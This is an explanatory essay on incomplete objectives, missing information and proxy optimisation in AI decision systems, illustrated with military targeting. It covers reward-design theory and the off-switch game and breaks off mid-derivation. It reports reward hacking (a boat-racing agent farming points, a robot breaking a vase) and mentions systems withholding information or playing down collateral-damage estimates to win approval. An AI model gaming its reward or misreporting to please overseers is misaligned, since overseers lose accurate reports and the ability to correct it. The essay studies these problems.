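# Incomplete objectives and missing context in AI decision-making

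## What an AI system is told, and what it is not told

Courts, welfare offices, companies and military headquarters now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to rank cases, recommend actions and sometimes make the decisions. Each system works from inputs, which are the data it receives about a case, and an objective, which is what its developers or users have built or instructed it to achieve. An objective can be a reward function, a score to predict or a written instruction. AI researchers have borrowed the word *principal* from economics, where it means the person or body on whose behalf someone else acts. A principal nearly always cares about more than the objective includes, and the inputs nearly always leave out facts relevant to the decision.

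Armed forces face a version of this problem even without AI, and their targeting procedures separate its parts unusually clearly. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, reports that UK targeting doctrine splits the advice a commander receives. The legal adviser addresses the "could we" question of whether a strike would comply with international law, and the policy adviser addresses the "should we" question. Summers argues that lawyers have established rules to apply, while no fixed rule settles the policy question. A lawful strike can anger a third party whose support a peace settlement needs, divide a coalition, or lead local people to stop giving troops intelligence.

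Other official documents also separate questions of law from questions of policy. A 2012 instruction, which appears in an earlier edition of NATO's targeting manual (NATO, 2016), requires British forces to use NATO doctrine wherever they can. Under the current edition, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), targeting guidance may be stricter than the law for policy reasons but never looser. A "restricted target" in that edition is a valid target that commanders may not attack freely, sometimes for political reasons. The checklist in the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Good Operation* (2018) also has separate headings for what Britain should do and how to ensure that the action is lawful. However, legal and political advice do not have equal standing. NATO's minimum targeting staff consists of intelligence and operations personnel and a legal adviser, and a political adviser joins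 only when required.

The "could we" question also takes judgement. The law forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and NATO treats its numerical estimates of collateral damage as an aid to the commander's judgement of what is excessive, not a replacement for it. The distinction still holds, because a target can pass every legal test and still be a bad idea to attack.

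### A lawful target and a divided coalition

A *decision support system* is software that sorts, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes how Maven identifies potential targets and queues them for military leaders to consider, and how AI tools, including Anthropic's language model Claude, flagged targets for commanders in the 2026 Iran war. Some members of Congress have asked whether AI contributed to a strike that hit an Iranian school.

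A hypothetical system of this type ranks lawful targets by military value. Its inputs include each target's location, function, estimated civilian casualties and the lawyers' verdict. It ranks an enemy headquarters first and a fuel depot second. The headquarters is in a town that matters a great deal to one coalition partner's public, and that partner's government has privately told the commander's political adviser that it will leave the coalition if anyone bombs the town.

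The system is given information about military value and lawfulness. Its objective includes military value, and it uses lawfulness to filter out unlawful options. It is not told about the partner's warning, and its objective does not include keeping the coalition united.

Numbers make it easier to see that these are separate faults. Let V be military value, 90 for the headquarters and 70 for the depot. Let K be the expected damage to the coalition on a scale from 0 to 1, so that K is 1 for the headquarters and 0 for the depot. A principal who cares about both would rank targets by

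V − wK,

where w is the amount of military value the principal would give up to avoid a complete split. The system ranks by V alone. That amounts to setting w at zero, and the headquarters comes first.

If an analyst enters K in the database, the ranking stays the same, because no term in the objective refers to K. If the developers instead add the term −wK to the objective but nobody enters the warning, K stays at zero for every target, and the headquarters still comes first. The order can change only if both fixes are made and w is greater than 20.

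The warning is *missing information*, a fact that bears on the decision but is not among the system's inputs. Coalition unity is an *omitted goal*, something the principal values but the objective leaves out. More data fixes missing information but not an omitted goal. A system might, however, estimate w fairly well from many past cases in which commanders passed over valuable targets for the sake of an ally. But those cases would be data about what the principal wants, and they would help only because an engineer had designed the system to learn its objective from them.

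Information can also be missing when the parties agree on goals. UK Defence Journal reports a warning that, in coalition operations, one force could identify a site as a collateral damage risk while an ally's unconnected targeting system marks the same site as a legitimate target. Both forces presumably want to spare the civilians, so sharing the data would solve most of the problem.

The armed forces have an older way to account for omitted political goals, the restricted target list. Staff who foresee the partner's objection can put the headquarters on the list, and NATO requires them to state precisely how the restriction limits an attack, how long it lasts and who may lift it. Software could process such an entry as easily as a map reference. But a person has to make the judgement behind each entry first, and the list holds only the objections that somebody foresaw. Staff may also have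 little time to make that judgement. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) contrasts deliberate targeting, which often allows days or weeks of preparation, with dynamic targeting, in which the target may emerge within 24 hours of the strike. It also cites a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. It is hard to see how a political staff could ask about the allies' views on each of those.

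### Three kinds of context, and the authority to weigh them

*Context* means the facts and aims that surround a decision. Situational context is what is happening in the particular case, such as who is inside the building tonight or whether a benefit claimant flagged by a fraud model spent last month in hospital. Often the objective already covers such a fact, but nobody recorded it.

Strategic context is how others will respond to a decision. An enemy may retaliate or move its next headquarters under a school, and benefit claimants may work out which answers raise a risk score. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022) says the country's military chief needs visibility and control of targeting because a tactical action can have a disproportionate strategic effect. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns that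 military AI systems may consistently recommend escalation because they optimise for tactical results and give too little weight to strategic and political consequences.

Political context concerns whose support or consent is at stake. It includes the coalition partner, the local community that Summers mentions and, in civilian settings, the voters and legislators who have to tolerate a policy. The three kinds of context overlap, since a partner's departure is both a response to the strike and a loss of consent. Political context is also the most likely of the three to be missing from both the inputs, because governments give such warnings in confidence, and the objective, because few officials would want to write down what an ally is worth.

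*Contextual judgement* means deciding how much such facts and aims should count in a particular case. In the example, it is the choice of w. If w is 15, the headquarters still ranks first and the principal accepts the partner's anger; if w is 40, the depot ranks first. Information about the partner's intentions, however complete, does not determine w by itself.

Choosing an option also requires the authority to choose it. *In good faith* (2021), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, states that legal advisers formally advise and commanders decide. A policy adviser may also understand the ally perfectly and still have no right to decide that the coalition matters more than the headquarters. Some choices are beyond the commander's authority too. NATO requires "sensitive targets" to be reviewed and approved at the alliance's strategic level or in national capitals,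 and Tollast and colleagues note that ministers and senior officials make certain decisions that they cannot delegate.

In theory, a principal could fix the weight w in advance and leave the rest to the machine. NATO itself wants control of targeting delegated to the lowest level reasonably possible, and a fixed weight might work well enough where cases are similar. But the value of an ally's goodwill probably changes with the course of the war, which ally objects, and what other governments have promised that ally. In a coalition, several governments together are the principal, and they may not agree on w.

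### Four ways of giving a system a goal

How an objective comes to omit something depends on how people put it into the system. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, and the oldest method is for a designer to write the reward function by hand. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes this function as giving the value of every combination of state and action. The paper's example is a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned. The system scored highly by circling targets that gave points, and it did not finish the race. Points were a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants. A hand-written reward tends to leave out circumstances its designer never imagined and anything that is awkward to measure.

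Many of the systems in courts and public offices have no reward function of that sort. Their developers collect past cases, choose a recorded outcome, such as a missed court date or a confirmed fraud, and train a model to predict it in new cases. The recorded outcome is the label, and the objective is to predict it accurately. This objective leaves out anything nobody recorded. It also leaves out most of the decision, because a judge considering detention cares about the defendant's job and family as well as the court date, and a prediction does not include how the harm of detaining the wrong person compares with the harm of releasing the wrong person. A targeting model trained on whether past strikes destroyed their targets would have the same defect, since its data would not include what the allies did the following week.

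A third method is to learn the goal from human preferences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention work in which a robot predicts the reward function from people's feedback on some of its actions. Developers of language models usually show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a second model to predict these choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This method can capture things that no designer could spell out, but it tends to miss anything the raters could not see when judging, and the values of people who were not asked. An officer who compares two briefings on the headquarters can tell which is clearer, but not which will lose an ally. Approval is also a proxy, and a system can earn it by giving welcome news. IAPS identifies this danger in military systems, giving the example of software that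 plays down collateral damage estimates when accurate ones would complicate the mission.

People can now write an AI system's goal in ordinary language, but written instructions leave out what their writer takes for granted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, writing before this became common, illustrate the problem with a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties do not mean to require delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten, but the contract states neither exception. Between people, custom and law fill many of these gaps. A language model has absorbed a great deal of text about things like hurricanes and rotten food, so it may act on a goal that the instruction omits. Only tests can show how reliably a model fills such gaps, and whether it does so in the way the principal would.

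Real systems often combine these methods. Developers typically train a language model first to predict text and then on human preferences, and an operator adds instructions afterwards. Several groups of people who may never have met therefore shape the objective, and no single document contains all of it.

### Bringing in a person

The usual remedy for these gaps is to involve a person. In *deferral*, a system hands a decision to a person instead of acting, as when a model decides routine claims and passes unusual ones to a caseworker. A decision support system makes a recommendation but leaves the formal decision to a person in every case. If that person decides against the recommendation, this is called an *override*.

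An override can help when the person has *private information*, which is information that one party to a decision, human or machine, has and the other lacks. The political adviser's warning is an example. The machine may also have private information, such as a pattern across thousands of sensor records that no analyst could read in a week, and a person who then overrides it loses the benefit of that information. The opposite failure is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. An officer with the partner's warning in a folder on the desk may approve the headquarters because it came first on the list. An officer who never received the warning will probably approve it too, but the missing information is enough to explain that decision.

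Officials tend to offer only the assurance that a person decides. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee in 2026, according to Lyngaas. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, disputed that this is enough at a congressional hearing that September. She said that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, and that the person making the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Summers shares the concern and wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements should remain human. Both argue from experience and principle, and neither measures how often a person at the end of the process catches what the system lacks. To make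 up for what is missing, someone must have the missing fact, care about the omitted goal, have the authority to weigh it, and act in time.

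## Theory: why objectives are incomplete and what optimising them costs

AI researchers have struggled to write down everything that matters since nearly the start of the field. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described actions and their effects in formal logic, so that a computer could find a plan by proving that it would work. In one example, a person looks up a number and telephones someone. The proof had to assume that the person still has a telephone after looking up the number, which hardly anyone would think to state. A programmer might have to write a statement like this for every combination of a fact and an action, so a system with 1,000 facts and 100 actions could need 100,000 of them. McCarthy and Hayes called this the *frame problem*.

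Logicians later found compact ways to state that an action changes only what its description lists, but somebody still has to write the list. If the description of an air strike lists only the building and the houses around it, a planner that follows this rule will conclude that the strike does not affect the coalition.

McCarthy also named the *qualification problem*, the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to succeed. In *Circumscription* (1980), he gave the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other, but a reader can always think of another requirement. He proposed that the machine assume the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. People routinely reason this way, and it fails when there is an obstacle nobody has recorded.

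Today's language models have learned from text that rowing boats need oars, but they cannot learn from more training text that somebody borrowed a particular boat's oars yesterday.

### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek described the same gap in whole economies. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues against central planning by separating scientific knowledge, which a committee of experts might hold, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers. Such knowledge is spread across many people and goes out of date quickly. It is also lost in statistics, because a statistician has to add together things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the person on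 the spot should decide, and would learn enough about the rest of the economy from prices. If tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, and users economise on it without knowing why it is scarce.

Hayek's solution does not help in the coalition example because no market sets a price on an ally's goodwill. He was writing about the statistics of 1945, and a modern system can collect far more local detail, hour by hour. That weakens his argument for facts such as ship positions or free hospital beds. It weakens his argument less where people withhold facts on purpose, as the coalition partner did with its warning, or where the fact does not exist until somebody asks, such as a government's opinion of a strike it has not yet heard about.

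Michael Polanyi added that people cannot always report what they know even when they want to, and he called such knowledge *tacit knowledge*. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he observed that we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but usually cannot explain how. Machines have since learned to recognise faces without anyone stating the rules, so they can in principle acquire tacit knowledge. However, they learned from huge numbers of labelled photographs. There is much less data on political judgement, because coalitions seldom break up and nobody can observe what an ally would have done if the commander had chosen the other target.

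### Objectives as incomplete contracts

A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have long considered such contracts impossible in practice, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for largely the same reasons. The table pairs each reason for gaps in contracts with its counterpart for reward functions.

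| Why a contract has a gap | Counterpart in reward design |
|---|---|
| The drafters do not think of every circumstance | The designers do not think of every circumstance, and the system causes side effects |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | The designers decide not to spend more effort on finding and coding contingencies |
| A term would be costly to enforce, or courts might apply it wrongly | Engineers cannot successfully deploy the fuller reward in a learning system |
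| Nobody can observe, verify or clearly describe a circumstance | No known technique can learn the quantity concerned |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designers plan to revise the reward after seeing the system work |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gap if a dispute arises | The designers expect a third party to complete the reward later |
| One party hides information, or both leave out a term to limit manoeuvring | Designers withhold information to improve learning; a future system might withhold information to keep its reward |

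Some of these gaps are sensible choices. Designers who expect to learn a lot from the first months of use may do better to start with a simple reward and revise it than to guess at a complete one. No amount of effort would close other gaps, since no one can verify, for example, how angry the coalition partner would be. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and they want researchers to plan for them instead of treating them as mistakes.

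The comparison is imperfect. Employees have interests of their own, and economists design contracts to align those interests with the employer's. An AI system's designer chooses its goal, so their interests should already be aligned. A conflict arises when the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, because the system then increases its reward in ways that work against the designer's interests.

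A bigger difference is how the gaps get filled. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't cover vases. A human worker whose contract didn't mention vases either would walk around it, because law and custom add *implied terms* to the contract. A worker who broke the vase could have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel guilty.

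Adding a rule about breakages would not be enough, because how much the vase matters depends on the circumstances. The boxes could contain medical equipment that trauma patients need at once, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase could be sacred to those same patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that programming in a community's values is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They propose that machines learn to predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against those actions.

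A system could predict that a community would condemn an action and still give that no weight when choosing what to do. Language models have probably made the prediction much easier since the paper appeared in 2018, but a model that can explain why breaking the vase is wrong may still break it if its training rewarded only moving boxes. It is also unclear which community's judgement should count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses the same principal-agent framework to argue that alignment is a question of governance, which means asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Each government in a coalition could answer differently.

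### Rewarding only the tasks that are easy to measure

Economists have also studied what happens when an employer can measure some of an agent's tasks but not others. The best-known result comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply it to AI. A teacher, for example, prepares pupils for standardised tests and also teaches them to solve problems creatively. The school can easily measure test scores but can hardly measure creativity. If it pays for test scores, the teacher loses money by spending time on creativity, and so shifts time to test preparation. The school may do better to pay a flat salary, even though it can measure the scores. In general, the best reward for a measurable task takes into account the effort it draws away from unmeasurable ones, which sometimes means offering no reward for the measurable task.

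Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car. Designers can reliably reward a fast and legal journey, but they have trouble rewarding the small courtesies that keep traffic moving. A strong reward for speed would outweigh a weak and noisy reward for courtesy, so the designers may have to weaken the reward for speed on purpose. This goes against an engineer's instinct to improve whatever can be measured. The flat salary applies less well to AI. It works for teachers because many of them want their pupils to learn and will teach creativity without extra pay, while a system that learns only from reward has no such motive unless earlier training gave it one.

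Another idea from contract theory is to "sell the firm to the agent", so that the agent collects all the returns from its decisions. For a system that tags photographs on a social network, this might mean rewarding it for the network's size, staff retention and press coverage as well as for correct tags. Google's photo tagger once labelled Black people as gorillas, and an error like that would probably hurt all of these measures. This broader reward would cover more goals, but it would arrive late and depend on many things besides the tagger.

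### What Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved

None of this measures how much damage an incomplete objective does. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models when such an objective becomes harmful. The state of the world there is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute the principal cares about. The principal's utility, U(s), is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.

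The principal has to work through a "robot", which stands for any AI system. The robot receives a proxy utility function that refers to only J of the L attributes (J < L). It then moves the world step by step through possible states, along any route that eventually raises the proxy as high as resources allow.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility, U, is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, because users' attention is limited. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being extremely hard. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting value. The same happens with every other pair of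 attributes as the proxy.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower a missing attribute a little more, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and score higher. This may be harmless if the lowest value is tolerable.

The main theorem gives the condition for serious harm. For each level of utility u, there is a set of all the states that C allows and that have utility of at least u, ignoring the lower bounds bᵢ. The condition is that this set is *compact* for every u, which means roughly that moving far enough in any direction always reaches a state that C rules out or that has utility below u. The condition holds if and only if the following is true for every u, every continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it counts, and every attribute the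 proxy omits: if the omitted attribute's lowest value is low enough, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below.

One direction of the proof is short. The set of states worth at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can raise the proxy further by reducing the attribute the proxy omits and using the freed resources to increase one it includes. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so it must be worth less than u. A robot that maximises the proxy therefore also ends up in a state worth less than u.

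Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that diminishing returns, with some technical conditions, are enough to make the sets compact. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase requires. If each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, trades that were worthwhile at first must eventually become bad.

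The theorem is about omitted goals, not missing information. The model has no uncertainty, and a robot that could measure community well-being perfectly would still end up in the same state, because its proxy objective does not include well-being. The theorem therefore does not apply to a system whose objective includes coalition unity but which never receives the partner's warning.

### A worked example

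Suppose 10 units of resources are divided between two goods, x and y, so x + y = 10. The principal's utility is U = ln x + ln y, which has diminishing returns in both goods. The proxy counts only x.

| x (the proxy) | y | U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.6 |

When a system starts at (1, 9), utility rises until the goods are equal and then falls. The proxy keeps climbing, so someone who watched only x would see steady progress throughout. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 1 per cent and lowers utility by about 4.6 units, which is more than the principal had at the best point.

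The sensitivities here are 1/x and 1/y. At (8, 2) another unit of x is worth about 0.125, and the unit of y that pays for it is worth about 0.5, so the trade is already a poor one. (Strictly, the theorem requires a utility function defined for all numbers, and a logarithm exists only for positive ones. The argument still works, because U falls without limit as y approaches zero.)

### Do the assumptions hold?

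The example depends on things being able to get worse without limit. If a law kept y from falling below 2, the system would stop at (8, 2), and the principal would be only 0.45 worse off than at the best point. Restricting the target list has much the same effect in the coalition example. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) centres its critique of the theorem on this point. It uses two goods with U = x + y, the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and a minimum of zero for each good, which satisfies the compactness condition. Optimising a proxy that counts only x leads to about (4.25, 0), where U is 4.25. That is a loss if the starting point is (3, 3), where U is 6, but a gain if it is (2, 2), where U is 4. So optimising the proxy can leave the principal better off even when the theorem's condition holds.

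Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a floor. This exclusion is strange because proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. The coalition example has such a floor, since the damage K cannot exceed 1 and a single strike can reduce utility by at most w.

He offers two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum, so fully optimising the proxy misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* is stronger. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state in which that attribute falls to its minimum is worse than today. Optimising the proxy then ends in a state worse than the starting point, with or without a floor on utility. I would not expect a commander to check whether a set is compact, but a political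 adviser could assess Actual Balance by asking whether losing the whole coalition would be worse than the present position, whatever the campaign destroyed in exchange.

Neth also distinguishes ideal loss, which is how much worse the state the proxy leads to is than the best possible state, from actual loss, which is how much worse it is than the starting point. In his example, starting from (3, 3) gives an ideal loss of about 2.4 and an actual loss of 1.75. Starting from (2, 2) gives the same ideal loss but an actual loss of −0.25, which is a gain. A principal deciding whether to pay for better measurement should compare its price with the ideal loss.

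The theorem also assumes unlimited optimisation, so it describes where the process ends but not when the damage starts. Experiments suggest that it can start early. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues (2023), who optimised language models against a proxy reward and found that a gold-standard score first rose and then fell. It also cites related failures when a model only generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

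Measurement error can also turn optimisation from helpful to harmful, even when the proxy omits no attribute. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the gap between proxy and goal as random error. If very large errors are common compared with very large true values, the highest proxy scores come mostly from error. Further optimisation is then useless, or harmful if very large errors are even more common.

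The remaining assumption is that resources are scarce enough to force a trade-off between x and y. If there are resources to spare, a system can raise x without lowering y. Even scarcity does not guarantee harm. In Neth's example, where x + y ≤ 5 and U = x + 2y, a proxy that counts only y leads to the best possible state, because y always adds more utility than x for the same resources.

No real system meets all of these assumptions exactly, but recommender systems probably come closest, because they optimise continuously and users' attention is scarce. Even so, their owners change the metrics, so the proxy does not stay fixed. Language models are optimised hard during training, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that developers often stop training early, keep the model close to an earlier version, and freeze its parameters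 before release. A frozen model is not explicitly optimising anything, although some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were.

The theory applies less directly to a risk score in a court or welfare office. The score may predict the wrong thing, such as health cost instead of health need, but it does not itself move resources until nothing remains for the omitted goal. A targeting system falls somewhere between a risk score and the optimiser the theory describes. Aircraft and munitions are scarce, and a commander decides whether to act on the ranking, but a force that tried to process 3,000 targets a day would apply far more optimisation pressure than one that chose a few each week.

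### Naming every goal is not enough

Putting every attribute in the objective can also fail, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They study proxies that rise with every attribute the principal values but trade the attributes off differently than the principal would. Suppose the principal's utility is η or less in at least one state where no attribute can be increased without reducing another. Then, for some proxy of this kind, enough optimisation will drive the principal's utility down to η or less. In their example, a restaurant system's objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but the system ends up sacrificing satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

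In the logarithm example, the loss depends heavily on the form of the trade-off. A proxy of 2 ln x + ln y gives x twice its proper weight and leads to roughly (6.67, 3.33), where U is 3.10, a loss of only 0.12. The proxy 2x + y also counts both goods and favours x by two to one, but it has no diminishing returns, so optimising it moves everything to x and U falls without limit. In the coalition example, even an objective that included −wK would be inadequate if offending a second or third ally did much more damage than offending the first.

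Cross and colleagues prove a starker result for a world with finitely many states. If the principal regards no state as perfect, a single wrongly valued state is enough to allow the worst outcome. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and so four settings. The system values three settings correctly but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which the trains crash. These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe one of their own constructions as not particularly natural because it agrees with the principal almost everywhere except for a thin spike at the worst state.

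Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to specify to be safe. Their rewards lie between −1 and 1, so they do not need utility without a floor. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies between two baselines. The higher baseline is the value of acting with no knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes, which is useless but fairly harmless. The lower one comes from a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary objective. For an agent that fully optimises its proxy to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

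(1/p) × D

bits of information about the designer's true preferences. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome if it tried. D is a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, and it grows as the arbitrary objective's result gets closer to zero.

The size of this bound depends heavily on the values assumed. With a threshold of 0.5, 0.01 for the arbitrary objective and a p of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent because they suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. They do not measure these quantities in a real system. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any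 other. They also analyse a version in which an agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would remain very large.

### Two remedies, and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two solutions. One is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is also a gain in true utility. In the logarithm example, a robot that starts at (2, 5) with three units unused would raise x to 5 and reach the best point. But a robot that starts at (2, 8) could not improve anything, because raising x would require lowering y. The designer also has to protect attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard.

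The other remedy is for the principal to intervene at regular intervals and change the proxy or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing if the robot might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, because the principal's only safe move is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only as much as it needs to. If the proxy always consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment, small enough steps are certain to improve true utility.

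How far the system can move between checks is critical. A principal who starts at (2, 8) and checks after every unit of x will overshoot the best point by at most one unit, to (6, 4), where U is still 3.18. If the system can move 7.9 units between checks, the principal won't look again until it has reached (9.9, 0.1). Combining the remedies gives the strongest guarantee, which is that the process converges on the best possible state if the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes and the robot holds everything else constant.

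Neth objects that these remedies assume away the original difficulty, because a principal who could measure every attribute and its sensitivity in every state would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the more modest rule of optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse, and trying to build a better one. Marklund and colleagues give some support to limited optimisation. They prove that even an objective with very little information about the designer's preferences can beat the harmless baseline if the agent pursues it weakly enough, although a designer cannot tell from the proof how weakly that is. Cross and colleagues point to *quantilizers*, which choose from the top fraction of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

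Neth's rule requires a machine that lets people switch it off, a condition studied in a separate model called the off-switch game. It also requires somebody who can tell that things are getting worse, and why. A commander would see the number of destroyed targets every evening, but might not hear about the partner's anger for weeks, and by then many other events could explain it.

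## Theory: when a machine should defer to a person

Whether a machine lets people stop it depends partly on how it treats its objective. A person's objection gives it no new information if it treats the stated objective as a complete account of what its principal wants. If it instead treats the objective as evidence of what the principal wants, an objection is further evidence, and waiting for one can be worthwhile.

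### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a calculation. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot, Rob, to travel to a target. She expects grass lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. Rob then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward does not penalise lava, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into the lava.

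Inverse reward design works backwards from the reward Alice wrote to the one she had in mind. It assumes that she was more likely to write a particular reward if it would produce good results, by her own standards, in the world she was designing for. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV),

where V is the average true reward a robot would earn in that training world by following what Alice wrote, and β measures how good a designer she is. Rob calculates this for many candidate true rewards and then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each candidate is.

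A candidate reward that values grass highly becomes improbable, because Alice's reward would have produced poor results if that candidate were the true reward. But the training world has no lava, so V is the same whether the true reward penalises lava or ignores it. Rob therefore learns nothing about lava from Alice's failure to mention it.

Rob also needs a rule for acting on these beliefs, and maximising the average reward is not cautious enough. Suppose a route through lava saves time worth 4 points, and Rob thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that lava is harmless and a 10 per cent chance that it would lose him 20 points. Crossing gains 2 points on average, so Rob would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The worst case for crossing is a loss of 16 points, so Rob goes round.

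In simulations on small grid maps, this cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the reward literally. It usually avoided lava even without a lava detector, using only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot's inference became harder because it had to reason from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels instead of the raw readings.

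A targeting system could use the same reasoning. If its developers tested it only on campaigns that one country fought alone, the absence of coalition unity from its objective is little evidence of whether commanders care about allies. A cautious system would hesitate when a target first involved an ally, but only if something in its inputs looked unfamiliar. The partner's private warning doesn't change the database, so the town looks like any other. Inverse reward design can therefore help when the objective omits a goal, but not when the inputs lack the relevant information.

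The method has other limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, lists other things the machine must know, including which rewards the designer could have chosen and how the designer expected a machine to behave under each. Knowing this is realistic when the designer is Alice, but much less so for a language model whose objective came from several groups of people who never met.

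Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. A machine could also watch what people do, but this can leave it uncertain about their goal. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a machine cannot become certain of the true goal by seeing an action that is also best under a rival goal, however rational the person is. A commander who strikes the depot instead of the headquarters may want to spare the ally or to save expensive munitions. If the two explanations were equally likely before the strike, and the depot is the only best choice under both, they remain equally likely afterwards.

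### Acting, stopping or asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the standard model of whether a machine should ask a person before acting. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0 to the person), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

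Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The options are worth:

- acting: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- stopping: 0
- deferring to a fully informed person: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring is better because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Its advantage over the next best option is 6, the expected loss that the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting or stopping, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good. The robot gives up nothing to learn the person's decision, and information obtained this way cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

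Now let the person make the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.3 × e × (−20) = 7 − 13e.

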